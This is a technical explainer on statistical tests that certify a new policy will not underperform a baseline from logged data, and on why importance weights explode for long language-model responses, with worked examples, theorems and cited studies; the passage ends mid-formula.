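# Why certified policy improvement tests break down for large language models

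## How a certified policy improvement test works

A certified policy improvement test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether to replace one decision rule, or *policy*, with another. A policy assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. Actions earn a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went, and policies are judged by their average reward. An organisation that already runs one policy, the *baseline*, has records of the situations it met, the actions it took and the rewards that followed, called the *logged data*. The test uses these data to assess whether a proposed new policy, the *candidate*, is good enough to replace the baseline, although nobody has run the candidate yet. The probability of accepting an inadequate candidate is at most δ, which the user sets beforehand, for example at 5%. If the evidence is too weak, the baseline stays in place.

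"Good enough" usually means *non-degradation*, which requires the candidate's expected reward to be no lower than the baseline's, or lower by at most a stated margin. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem this way, with an admissible error and a confidence level to choose.

The simplest way to evaluate a candidate policy is to run it, but in some fields running a bad policy does real harm. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) listed patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses and the automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol among the applications held back by this concern. The paper itself studied online advertising, where a bad policy costs a lot of money. Methods for estimating a candidate's reward from another policy's data (*off-policy evaluation*) already existed,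 but for sequences of decisions they did not show how far to trust the estimate. Since these estimates vary a great deal from one data set to the next, an estimate alone could not justify deployment.

### The steps of the test

The evaluation paper gave a lower confidence bound on a candidate's expected reward. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built a complete decision procedure around that bound in the same year. The data are *trajectories*, each a full episode of situations, actions and rewards. An episode's *return* is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user chooses δ and a required performance level, typically the baseline's average return.

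The procedure first splits the trajectories, putting a fifth into a training set and the rest into a test set. Without the split, it would choose and test the candidate policy on the same data. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), compares this to forming a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then testing it on the same data. If two bad policies each have a chance δ of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can reach 2δ, and a computer search goes through far more than two policies. When Thomas tried the procedure without a split, the error rates were much too high.

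The next step is to search for a candidate policy using only the training set. Any learning algorithm would do, since a poor choice makes it less likely that the test certifies an improvement but cannot break the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues used the training data to predict the lower bound each policy would later get on the test set. Their search picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none looks likely to pass. This search overfits when there are few trajectories, so they also tried a version that considers only blends of the baseline with another policy. For example, if the baseline takes an action 40% of the time and the blend weights the two policies equally, the blend must take that action between 20% and 70% of the time.

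The procedure then uses the test set to estimate how well the single surviving candidate would perform, although the baseline produced every trajectory in the set. It multiplies each trajectory's return by an *importance weight*, the candidate's probability of producing that trajectory divided by the baseline's. A trajectory that the candidate would produce twice as often as the baseline counts double. The procedure uses the weighted returns to compute a lower bound that stays below the candidate's true expected return with probability 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the required level, the procedure outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

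Thomas and colleagues offered three ways to compute the bound. They called the procedure "safe" when it used a concentration inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They called it "semi-safe" when it used Student's t-test or a bootstrap, which need less data but only approximately keep the error rate within δ.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad policy. It does not give the probability that a policy which has passed is good. Thomas describes a procedure that returns "no solution found" with probability 1 − δ whatever the data, and otherwise returns some policy. This procedure meets the guarantee even if every policy it returns is bad. A procedure that never accepts anything also meets it, so a useful test must also accept real improvements, using an amount of data that somebody can collect. The guarantee covers one round of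 testing, so over k rounds the chance of at least one bad acceptance can grow to kδ. It also assumes that the future resembles the period of the logs, which in advertising is doubtful enough that firms commonly retrain their policies every day.

### Why the weighted average is right on average

Write π₀ for the baseline, π for the candidate, R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ, and W(τ) = π(τ)/π₀(τ) for its importance weight. When the trajectories come from the baseline, the expected weighted return is

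Σ π₀(τ) · W(τ) · R(τ) = Σ π₀(τ) · [π(τ)/π₀(τ)] · R(τ)

= Σ π(τ) · R(τ),

which is the candidate's expected return. The weighted average is therefore *unbiased*. One never needs to know how the environment behaves, because its probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel. What remains of W is the product, over the steps of the episode, of the candidate's probability for the action taken divided by the baseline's.

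The second line requires that the baseline could have produced anything the candidate might produce. If the candidate sometimes takes an action that the baseline never takes, the logs contain no record of it and the sum omits those terms. Because returns are never negative here, the omission can only lower the estimate, and Thomas and colleagues showed in the evaluation paper that the lower bound remains valid.

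For example, a website might show each visitor advertisement A or B. The baseline shows A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and the candidate reverses the proportions. Visitors click on A 50% of the time and on B 90% of the time, though the tester does not know this. The baseline earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 clicks per visitor, and the candidate would earn 0.82. In the log, each showing of A has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each showing of B has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. A typical test set of 100 visits contains 40 clicks on A and 18 on B, so the weighted average is (40 × 0.25 + 18 × 4)/100 = 0.82, which equals the candidate's true click rate.

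Most of that 0.82 comes from 18 clicks that each count fourfold, so the weighted returns vary widely. Their standard deviation is about 1.5, compared with 0.38 for a plain click under the candidate. The t-test puts the 95% lower bound at 0.57, just short of 0.58, so the test returns "no solution found" even though the candidate is much better. With 1,000 visits in the same proportions, the bound rises to 0.74 and the candidate passes. If the site had shown the candidate's choices to visitors directly, 100 visits would have been enough for a bound of about 0.76.

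### The scale of the original experiments

Thomas and colleagues tried their procedure on three problems. In each, they set δ to 0.05 and the required level to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The smallest problem was a gridworld, a 4 × 4 board on which the policy has at most ten steps to move a piece from one corner to the opposite one. It has four possible moves and receives a penalty of 1 for each step. In the version in Thomas's dissertation, every variant of the test tried could improve the policy using 700 trajectories.

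Mountain car is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The concentration inequality never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories, but 900 were enough to certify an improvement, or 400 when the search considered only blends with the baseline. The bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The tests made no mistakes in the gridworld or in advertising, and their error rate in mountain car was under 0.6%, where 5% was allowed.

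The advertising problem used a simulator fitted to a large company's web traffic. The two papers differ greatly in how much data they needed. In the improvement paper, a few thousand trajectories were enough. In the evaluation paper, which used another company's data, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million trajectories to certify one candidate at 95% confidence. That candidate earned about 0.086 clicks per visitor over 20 advertisements, against 0.0765 for the baseline. A gain of about one click per hundred visitors is hard to detect when most visitors never click. The improvement paper also ran its test repeatedly and collected new data from each policy it accepted, which makes the next step easier to certify. Two million trajectories was still practical for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day.

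The method worked, but the amount of data it needed depended heavily on the problem. The episodes were also short, with few choices at each step. The gridworld had ten steps and four actions, and the simulator had twenty steps and two classes of advertisement. Episode length matters because W is a product over steps.

### Other goals, and a recent replication of the error rate

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended this design from average reward to any measure g of unwanted behaviour that one can estimate from data, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They called such algorithms *Seldonian*. The user supplies g and δ, and the algorithm must keep g at or below zero with probability at least 1 − δ. It selects a candidate using one part of the data, tests the candidate's safety on the other, and may again return "no solution found". Non-degradation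 is the special case in which the unwanted behaviour is a fall in the main objective.

Their medical example shows why the general form might be useful. The policy was a rule for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, tested on a metabolic simulator. A conventional algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it could safely improve on the initial rule with one to five months of data.

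*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that such tests limit wrong acceptances as promised. Its candidate policies can abstain when the training data leave the better action unclear, in which case the baseline chooses the action. The test computes a lower bound on the difference in performance between candidate and baseline, so it doesn't treat the baseline's performance as exactly known. It also tightens the confidence level to allow for trying up to five candidates. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, with δ = 0.05, the rate of wrong acceptances stayed at or below 0.05. With 1,000 or more observations, the method also found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 test, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better.

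This is good evidence about an easy setting. Each case involved a single choice between two actions, and the logging policy chose each with a known probability of at least 0.1, so no observation could have a weight above ten. The bound relied on a normal approximation, which is reasonable for weights of that size.

### Language models as policies

A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The deployed model is the baseline, a version trained further (*fine-tuned*) is the candidate, and the logged data are prompts with the baseline's responses. Researchers have already applied this design to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) pairs candidate selection with a safety test for fine-tuned models. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*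 (2026) applies an accept-or-keep rule to best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N responses and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The rule moves from one draw to several only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive, and its guarantee holds in the limit of large samples.

There are two ways to describe a response. The first is to treat the whole response as one action, chosen from an enormous set. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens.

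In the second description, each token is an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formalizes this by defining the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far. Choosing a token fully determines the next state, because the token is appended to the text. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, when the response receives its score. The number of tokens, T, is the *horizon*.

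The choice of description does not affect the importance weight. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so W is the product of T *token ratios*, each of which is the candidate's probability for a token, given the text before it, divided by the baseline's. Language models suit the test better than hospitals do in one respect, because a language model computes the probability of every token it writes, whereas nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would have prescribed another drug. However, the operator must record the distribution actually used for sampling. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives all others probability zero, and their logs then cannot be used to evaluate a candidate that uses those other tokens.

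Besides text, the logs may contain *reward data* or *preference data*. Reward data attach a number to each response. The number may come from a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer, or from a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgements to score responses. Preference data contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. They give no score for either response on its own. The 2015 test needs a return for every logged item, so it can use reward data directly but preference data only after conversion.

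The *KL divergence* is one measure of how far a candidate has moved from its baseline. It is the average of log W over responses drawn from the candidate, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. In the advertising example it is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or about 0.83 nats. For a language model, one can estimate it by adding up the logarithms of the token ratios along sampled responses, as in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward during fine-tuning to keep the model from producing responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

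The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of fresh samples from the candidate that would be as informative as the weighted log. The usual formula is (ΣW)²/ΣW², summed over the logged items. It gives n, the number of items, if all weights equal 1, and about 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. For the 100 visits in the advertising example, it gives 100²/325, or about 31. The formula uses only the weights and can overstate the effective sample size. For the plain weighted average, comparing variances directly gives about 7 for the same visits.

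## How importance weights grow with the length of a response

In the advertising example no weight exceeded 4, because each visit involved a single choice. A response of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 choices, and its weight W is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences at each token multiply into enormous differences between whole responses. This problem arises when engineers train a language model on text that an older version of it wrote. In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that the variance of W grows exponentially with the response length T, which makes plain importance weighting impractical for long sequences.

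### The second moment of the weight

Write ρ for the token ratio at some position. Given the text so far, the baseline picks token v with probability π₀(v), so the average ratio is

Σ π₀(v) · [π(v)/π₀(v)] = Σ π(v) = 1.

The average of the squared ratio is Σ π(v)²/π₀(v). It equals 1 if the two models assign the same token probabilities at this position and exceeds 1 otherwise. If we write this average as 1 + c, then c is the variance of the token ratio, because the ratio itself has mean 1.

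Suppose that c is the same at every position, whatever the text so far. W² is the product of the squared ratios. Averaging over the last token replaces its squared ratio by 1 + c, averaging over the token before it does the same, and so on back to the first. The result is

E[W²] = (1 + c)^T,

while the mean of W stays at 1. In a log of n responses the weights therefore add up to about n and their squares to about n(1 + c)^T. The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², is then about n/(1 + c)^T.

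For example, suppose that at each position the baseline picks each of two words with probability 50%, while the candidate picks the first with probability 55% and the second with 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average of their squares is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01, so c = 0.01. Few people would notice this difference in a single sentence. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the second moment is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, so 100,000 logged responses are about as informative as five sampled directly from the candidate.

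| Tokens (c = 0.01) | Second moment of W | Effective size of 100,000 logged responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | below 1 |

The effective sample size of an actual log cannot fall below 1. A value below 1 in the table means that the log is far too small for its sums to be close to their expected values. Even at 1,000 tokens, the estimate is poor. If every response earned a reward of 1, the weighted average over 100,000 responses would have a standard error of about 0.46.

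### How close the two models must stay

To keep the second moment fixed as the response length T grows, c must shrink in proportion to 1/T, because (1 + k/T)^T approaches the constant e^k. A log's effective sample size is half its nominal size when k is about 0.69. At 1,000 tokens, this allows c = 0.0007, so the candidate can shift a 50/50 choice to at most 51.3% against 48.7%. For an agent run of 100,000 tokens, c must be about 0.000007, which limits the shift to 50.13% against 49.87%. With c = 0.01, the second moment for such a run would be about 10⁴³².

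Agent runs may also have a larger c. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a random test to decide whether to accept a token from an older policy as if the newer one had written it. The test rejects more tokens the further apart the two policies are, and it accepted fewer when a model was searching for information with tools than when it was solving mathematics problems. The programs that train a model and those that generate its text can also compute different token probabilities from identical parameters, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. An operator who logs probabilities with one program and evaluates with the other would find weights other than 1 even for an unchanged model.

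A constant c is a simplification, since fine-tuning changes some positions much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used competition mathematics to compare a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one.

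The weights can grow large even when the change is concentrated in a few places. If only 20 of 1,000 positions change, but the candidate turns an even choice at each of them into 90% against 10%, then c is 0.64 at those positions and the second moment is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. This is almost the same as for 1,000 small shifts. A developer also can't undo the large shifts to make the test easier, because the improvement that the test is supposed to certify comes largely from the positions with extreme ratios. The Qwen team let the original model write solutions and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which progressively recovered the gains from training. Replacing the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices brought performance back down to the original level.

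### Most responses count for almost nothing

The logarithm of W is a sum of many small terms, so a normal distribution is a reasonable model for it. W has mean 1 under the baseline, so if log W has variance σ², the mean of log W must be −σ²/2. The second moment of W is then e^(σ²). In the running example, σ² is 9.95, so the median weight is e^(−4.98), or about 0.007, although the mean is 1.

Under this model, only about 6% of the logged responses have a weight above 1. Half of the expected total weight lies on responses with weights above 145, and a log of 100,000 responses contains about 80 of these. A tenth of the total lies on responses with weights above 8,200. A log of this size contains 0.46 of them on average, so most such logs contain none, and their estimates tend to be too low. Some logs contain one or more, and each adds at least 0.08 to the average if its reward is 1. The estimate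 is still right on average over all possible logs, but the operator has only one log to compute it from.

A log can miss the responses with the largest weights and still show no sign of a problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed this with 100 coin flips, using samples from a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The standard deviation estimated from the data stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, even when the error was large. They suggested checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations, and trusting the estimate only if this share is small, for example below 1%. They also gave a counterexample in which nearly all the missing weight is on one rare outcome and the check fails.

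### The sample size depends exponentially on the KL divergence

The second moment describes the variance, which a few extremely rare weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis instead studied how many samples are needed for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. They found that this takes roughly exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence, the average of log W over the candidate's own responses.

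The theorem has two halves. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n = exp(L + t), the average absolute error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log W > L + t/2),

where P refers to responses from the candidate. For n = exp(L − t), suppose that every reward is 1. The probability that the estimate reaches even 1 − η, for any η between 0 and 1, is then at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log W ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − η).

With too few samples, then, the estimate usually falls well short of the true value of 1.

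Both halves of the theorem are informative only if log W stays close to L when the candidate writes the responses. If the typical fluctuation of log W is s, the logarithm of the required sample size is within a few multiples of s of L. When W is the product of many similar, independent choices, L grows like T and s only like √T, so this uncertainty shrinks relative to L as responses get longer. The lower half applies to the least favourable reward function, and some others need fewer samples. This is unlikely to help with a fine-tuned candidate, because training moves probability towards responses with high rewards, so the rewards are close to 1 where the weights are large. A second theorem in the same paper shows that dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n does not avoid the threshold either.

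| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed, exp(KL) | Second moment of W if log W is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At ten nats, a busy service can log enough responses for a rough estimate. At fifty nats, eight billion people each logging one response per second would need about 20,000 years to collect enough.

The running example has a KL divergence of 5.0 nats, so the theorem puts the threshold near 150 responses, far below the 21,000 that the second moment suggests. This threshold, exp(KL), is closer to a minimum than to a recommended sample size. At 5 nats the typical fluctuation of log W is 3.2 nats, and the range of one fluctuation either way runs from 6 to 3,500 responses. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since found the exact condition for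 convergence when estimating a probability, such as a success rate. For an outcome that always occurs, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the candidate, divided by n, tends to zero. With 150 logged responses, about half of the candidate's responses have weights above 150. With 100,000, about 2% still have weights above 100,000, and a single one of them in the log would add more than 1 to an average that should lie between 0 and 1. If the fluctuations have no upper limit, as under a normal curve, log n must exceed the KL divergence by many times s.

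The size of the log also limits how far the candidate may move, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests. The limit is about the natural logarithm of the number of responses, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 responses and 20.7 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats.

### How far fine-tuned models move

A tester can estimate the KL divergence before scoring any responses, but a plain average of log W over sampled responses is noisy and can be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, instead compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of the sampled responses and add these up. Their estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never larger than that of the plain average.

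*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. It compares 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes, or a few hundred tokens. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats per text, which would require some 10¹¹⁷ responses. This is an approximation from a fixed collection of texts, and the models' own responses might differ less. The scale may well also overstate practical differences, because storing models at 8-bit precision, which is meant to leave their behaviour nearly unchanged, gave a slightly higher median of 0.44 bits per byte. But even a tenth of the fine-tuning figure, 27 nats, would require about 500 billion responses.

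Reinforcement learning probably moves models less than these figures suggest. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They averaged over the base model's responses rather than the fine-tuned model's, so their divergence is not quite the L of the theorem. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with a KL penalty, suggests that these two divergences nearly agree while the model stays close to its starting point. It also warns that long training runs may move the model much further. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), the whole-response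 divergence of an 8-billion-parameter model rose gradually during training, so the earliest versions would be the easiest to test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports divergences of 0.0064 and 0.95 at the first generated token. If the smaller value held at every position, a response of 1,000 tokens would reach 6.4 nats, within the budget of log 100,000 (about 11.5 nats), and one of 10,000 tokens would reach 64 nats. However, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions most at the opening of a response, and that the divergence then drops sharply. Multiplying an opening value by T would therefore overestimate the total, but the later positions must still be counted, since 1,000 differences of 0.001 nats add up to 1 nat.

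Given these measurements, a test could still work on short responses if a strong KL penalty has kept the candidate close to the baseline. For a log of 100,000 responses, the budget of 11.5 nats allows 0.0115 nats per token in a 1,000-token response and about 0.0001 in a 100,000-token response. A long agent run would have to stay within the smaller figure on average, including at the tokens where training made its useful changes. Best-of-N sampling is an exception. A response is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw, so its weight cannot exceed N, however long it is.

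### Why dropping or merging ratios helps little

*Per-decision* weighting is an older remedy for long episodes. If rewards arrive during the episode, a reward at step t cannot depend on later actions, so its weight needs only the first t ratios. Dropping the later ratios leaves the estimate unbiased because they have mean 1 whatever came before. In the gridworld, where every step had a penalty, the weights on early penalties would stay small.

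When the only reward comes at the end of a response, it depends on all T tokens, so its per-decision weight is the full W and the estimate is unchanged. If the reward for a 1,000-token response came in ten equal instalments, one every 100 tokens, per-decision weighting would cut the second moment in the running example from 21,000 to about 720. Agents that earn credit for subtasks could benefit from this. The last instalment would still be weighted by the full product, though, so the second moment would still grow exponentially with T.

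Another family of methods reweights the *states* that a policy visits. Instead of multiplying the ratios along one path, these methods estimate how often the candidate would be in a given state relative to the baseline, and multiply by the ratio for the next action alone. For a state s at step t, this relative frequency equals

E[ρ₁ρ₂ … ρ₍ₜ₋₁₎ | state s at step t],

the average product over all the baseline's paths that lead to s. Averaging smooths out the extremes when many paths meet. Ten steps with four moves give about a million move sequences in the gridworld, but the board has only 16 squares, so large numbers of sequences share each square.

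In text, no two paths lead to the same state, because each state contains every token that led to it. The average therefore covers a single path and equals the product of its ratios, and multiplying by the next ratio gives back the original weight. Paths could share states if prefixes with the same meaning were treated as one, or if an agent's situation were described by the files it has changed rather than its full transcript. The weights would then be correct only if the merged prefixes were interchangeable, which the test would have to assume. That assumption may not hold, because a language model's next token depends on the exact text before it, and two prefixes that look equivalent may lead to different rewards.

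## What the size of the action space adds

In the certified test, the variance of W depends only on how far the candidate's probabilities are from the baseline's, so the enormous number of responses a language model can write does not explain the huge weights. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) made a related conjecture about training, that the size of the action space is a core cause of instability. In testing, a large action space causes a different problem. Almost every logged response occurs only once, so a tester cannot learn what a response is worth by averaging repeated observations of it.

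In the advertising example, suppose that A and B each come in 1,000 background colours, that colour has no effect on clicks, and that both policies pick it at random. There are now 2,000 actions instead of two, but each colour has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out of the weights. They are still 0.25 and 4, and the test gives the same result as before. However, two actions are enough to produce an extreme weight. If the baseline shows an advertisement once in a million visits and the candidate always shows it, the second moment of W is a million.

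With only two actions, the tester doesn't need weights. The log gives click rates of 40/80 = 0.5 for A and 18/20 = 0.9 for B, and combining these in the candidate's proportions gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) compared this method with importance weighting in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*. The weighted average fluctuates because clicks are random and because the log may contain more or fewer showings of B than expected. Averaging each advertisement separately removes the second source of error. In the example, the variance per visit falls from 2.23 to 0.30. With 100 visits, the 95% lower bound rises from 0.57 to about 0.73, so the candidate now passes.

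The same method fails with 2,000 coloured advertisements. A log of 100 visits covers at most 100 of them, and if the tester counts the unseen ones as zero, the expected estimate is about 0.02. Anyone who knows that colour doesn't affect the reward can merge the colours and recover the advantage, but nobody has a list of which differences between two texts don't affect their reward.

### Changing the policy only where data are plentiful

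*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, an algorithm that uses counts more cautiously. It counts how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the log. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability at that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N∧ times. For example, if the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the third falls below the threshold, the new policy keeps the third at 20% and gives 80% to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

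The theory behind the threshold gives

N∧ = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ).

Here V is the largest possible return, ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. If every pair reaches this count, the policy that looks best in the log is worse than the baseline by at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ. SPIBB extends the guarantee to logs in which some pairs have too few samples, by copying the baseline for those pairs.

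The formula requires a lot of data even in small problems. For one test problem, a gridworld with 25 squares, four moves and γ = 0.95, it requires about 33 million observations of every pair when V = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.05. Laroche and colleagues instead set the threshold by hand, at values like 5, 10 or 20. Over 100,000 repetitions, the algorithm's average performance in the worst 1% of runs almost always matched or beat the baseline, while an unconstrained learner fairly often produced catastrophic policies. But with a threshold of 20, the theorem allows a loss of more than 100 even though returns cannot exceed 1, so the evidence for safety came from the experiments. Hand-set thresholds are still standard practice, according to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

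For a language model, the states are prefixes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 100-token responses to a single prompt pass through about 10⁴⁹⁵ possible prefixes, and the original threshold is roughly proportional to this number. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a newer bound with a larger constant, 32 instead of 8, but a much smaller logarithm, log(8|X|²|A|²/δ), which is about 2,300 here. With ζ = δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is then about 30 million occurrences per state-action pair ignoring the horizon, and 300 billion with a horizon of 100. These counts are sufficient for the guarantee but may be more than it needs.

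A candidate that satisfies these rules is safe mainly because it barely differs from the baseline. The exact threshold hardly matters, because most prefixes occur only once. In a log of 100,000 different prompts with one response each, no pair occurs twice, so even a threshold of 2 forces the candidate to equal the baseline everywhere. Suppose instead that all 100,000 responses answer the same prompt and that the baseline chooses between two equally likely words at each position. Each additional token halves the counts, so with a threshold of 20, the candidate can differ from the baseline only in the first 12 tokens. If the baseline nearly always picks the same word, the counts stay high for longer, but the alternatives are too rare to reach the threshold.

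SPIBB has to learn where each action leads, but in text this is already known, because each token is added to the end. Only the reward of the finished response is unknown, and if a fixed program assigns it, a single observation is enough. However, the tester then has to count complete responses, which repeat even less often than prefixes. Engelen and colleagues needed far less data when they pooled the counts of state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities, such as squares with the same chance of slipping. For text, the tester would have to assume which prefixes or responses to pool.

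### Responses that the baseline could not have written

Importance weights don't require repeated responses, but they exist only for responses the baseline could have written, and common sampling settings rule many responses out. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. NVIDIA recommends a top-p of 0.95 for running the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 locally. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so it gives one response per prompt. A response with even one excluded token has no weight and never appears in the log.

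The lower bound stays valid without these responses, but they may hold almost all of the untruncated model's probability when responses are long. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics while sampling with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. The tokens that remained held about 99% of the model's probability on average. If each of 1,000 positions loses 1%, the same model without truncation would choose only permitted tokens in 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, of its responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the weighted average then has an expected value of at most about 0.00004, so even a model whose parameters had not changed would fail the test.

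A logging mistake can also invalidate the guarantee. The same paper notes that the text-generation program vLLM returns probabilities from before truncation by default. The actual sampling probabilities are higher because truncation redistributes the excluded tokens' probability among the permitted ones. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each of 1,000 positions, the true probability of a response is about 23,000 times the recorded one. Using the recorded values overstates every weight by this factor. The unchanged model would get a weight of 1 on every response, so the test would evaluate it by the rewards of truncated sampling, even if the operator plans to deploy it without truncation.

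*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to prevent the mismatch during training, and a tester could use either. The first is to apply the baseline's permitted sets to the candidate too. The test then certifies only the restricted candidate, and the operator would have to run the baseline alongside it in deployment to know which tokens to permit. The second is to turn truncation off while collecting the data, which exposes users to some unlikely text. Every weight is then defined, but some may be enormous. If the baseline gives a token a probability of one in a million and the candidate gives it 10%, that token's ratio is 100,000.

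### Rewards that the log cannot reveal

The log may lack the information that any test needs, so a cleverer test would not solve the problem. For example, the baseline might produce responses from a set B one time in a million, while the candidate produces them half the time. All other responses earn an average of 0.5 under either policy. If every response in B earns 1, the candidate's expected reward is 0.75, and if every response in B earns 0, it is 0.25. The baseline earns about 0.5 in both cases.

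About 90% of logs with 100,000 responses contain nothing from B. These logs look the same in both worlds, so any test must treat them the same way in both. With δ = 0.05, the test can accept the candidate at most 5% of the time in the bad world. In the good world, it can at best also accept whenever the log contains a response from B, which happens about 10% of the time, so it can accept the excellent candidate at most about 15% of the time. This argument requires fixing B before sampling. Otherwise, almost every response from the candidate would count as unseen, and the argument would wrongly rule out importance weighting even for a candidate very close to the baseline.

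Li and colleagues turned this reasoning into a lower bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least

¼ · π(B)² · P(the log contains nothing from B),

where π(B) is the candidate's probability of producing a response in B. In the running example with c = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, B can be the set of responses with weights above 8,200. The candidate produces these 10% of the time, yet about 63% of logs with 100,000 responses contain none. The formula gives a typical error of at least 0.04 for every possible method, which is enough to hide a modest improvement or a modest decline.

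They also showed that with K possible actions and at most √K observations, the error for the candidate that is hardest to evaluate is always at least a constant fraction of the reward range. For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, √K is about 10²²⁵. The hardest candidate mostly produces responses that the baseline rarely produces, so a large K alone does not make every candidate hard to evaluate.

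Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proved a bound that separates distance from the number of actions. A *contextual bandit* is a problem with one choice per situation, such as one whole response per prompt. If situations practically never repeat, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator from n logged items is at least

(E[W²s²] + E[W²R²]) / (700n),

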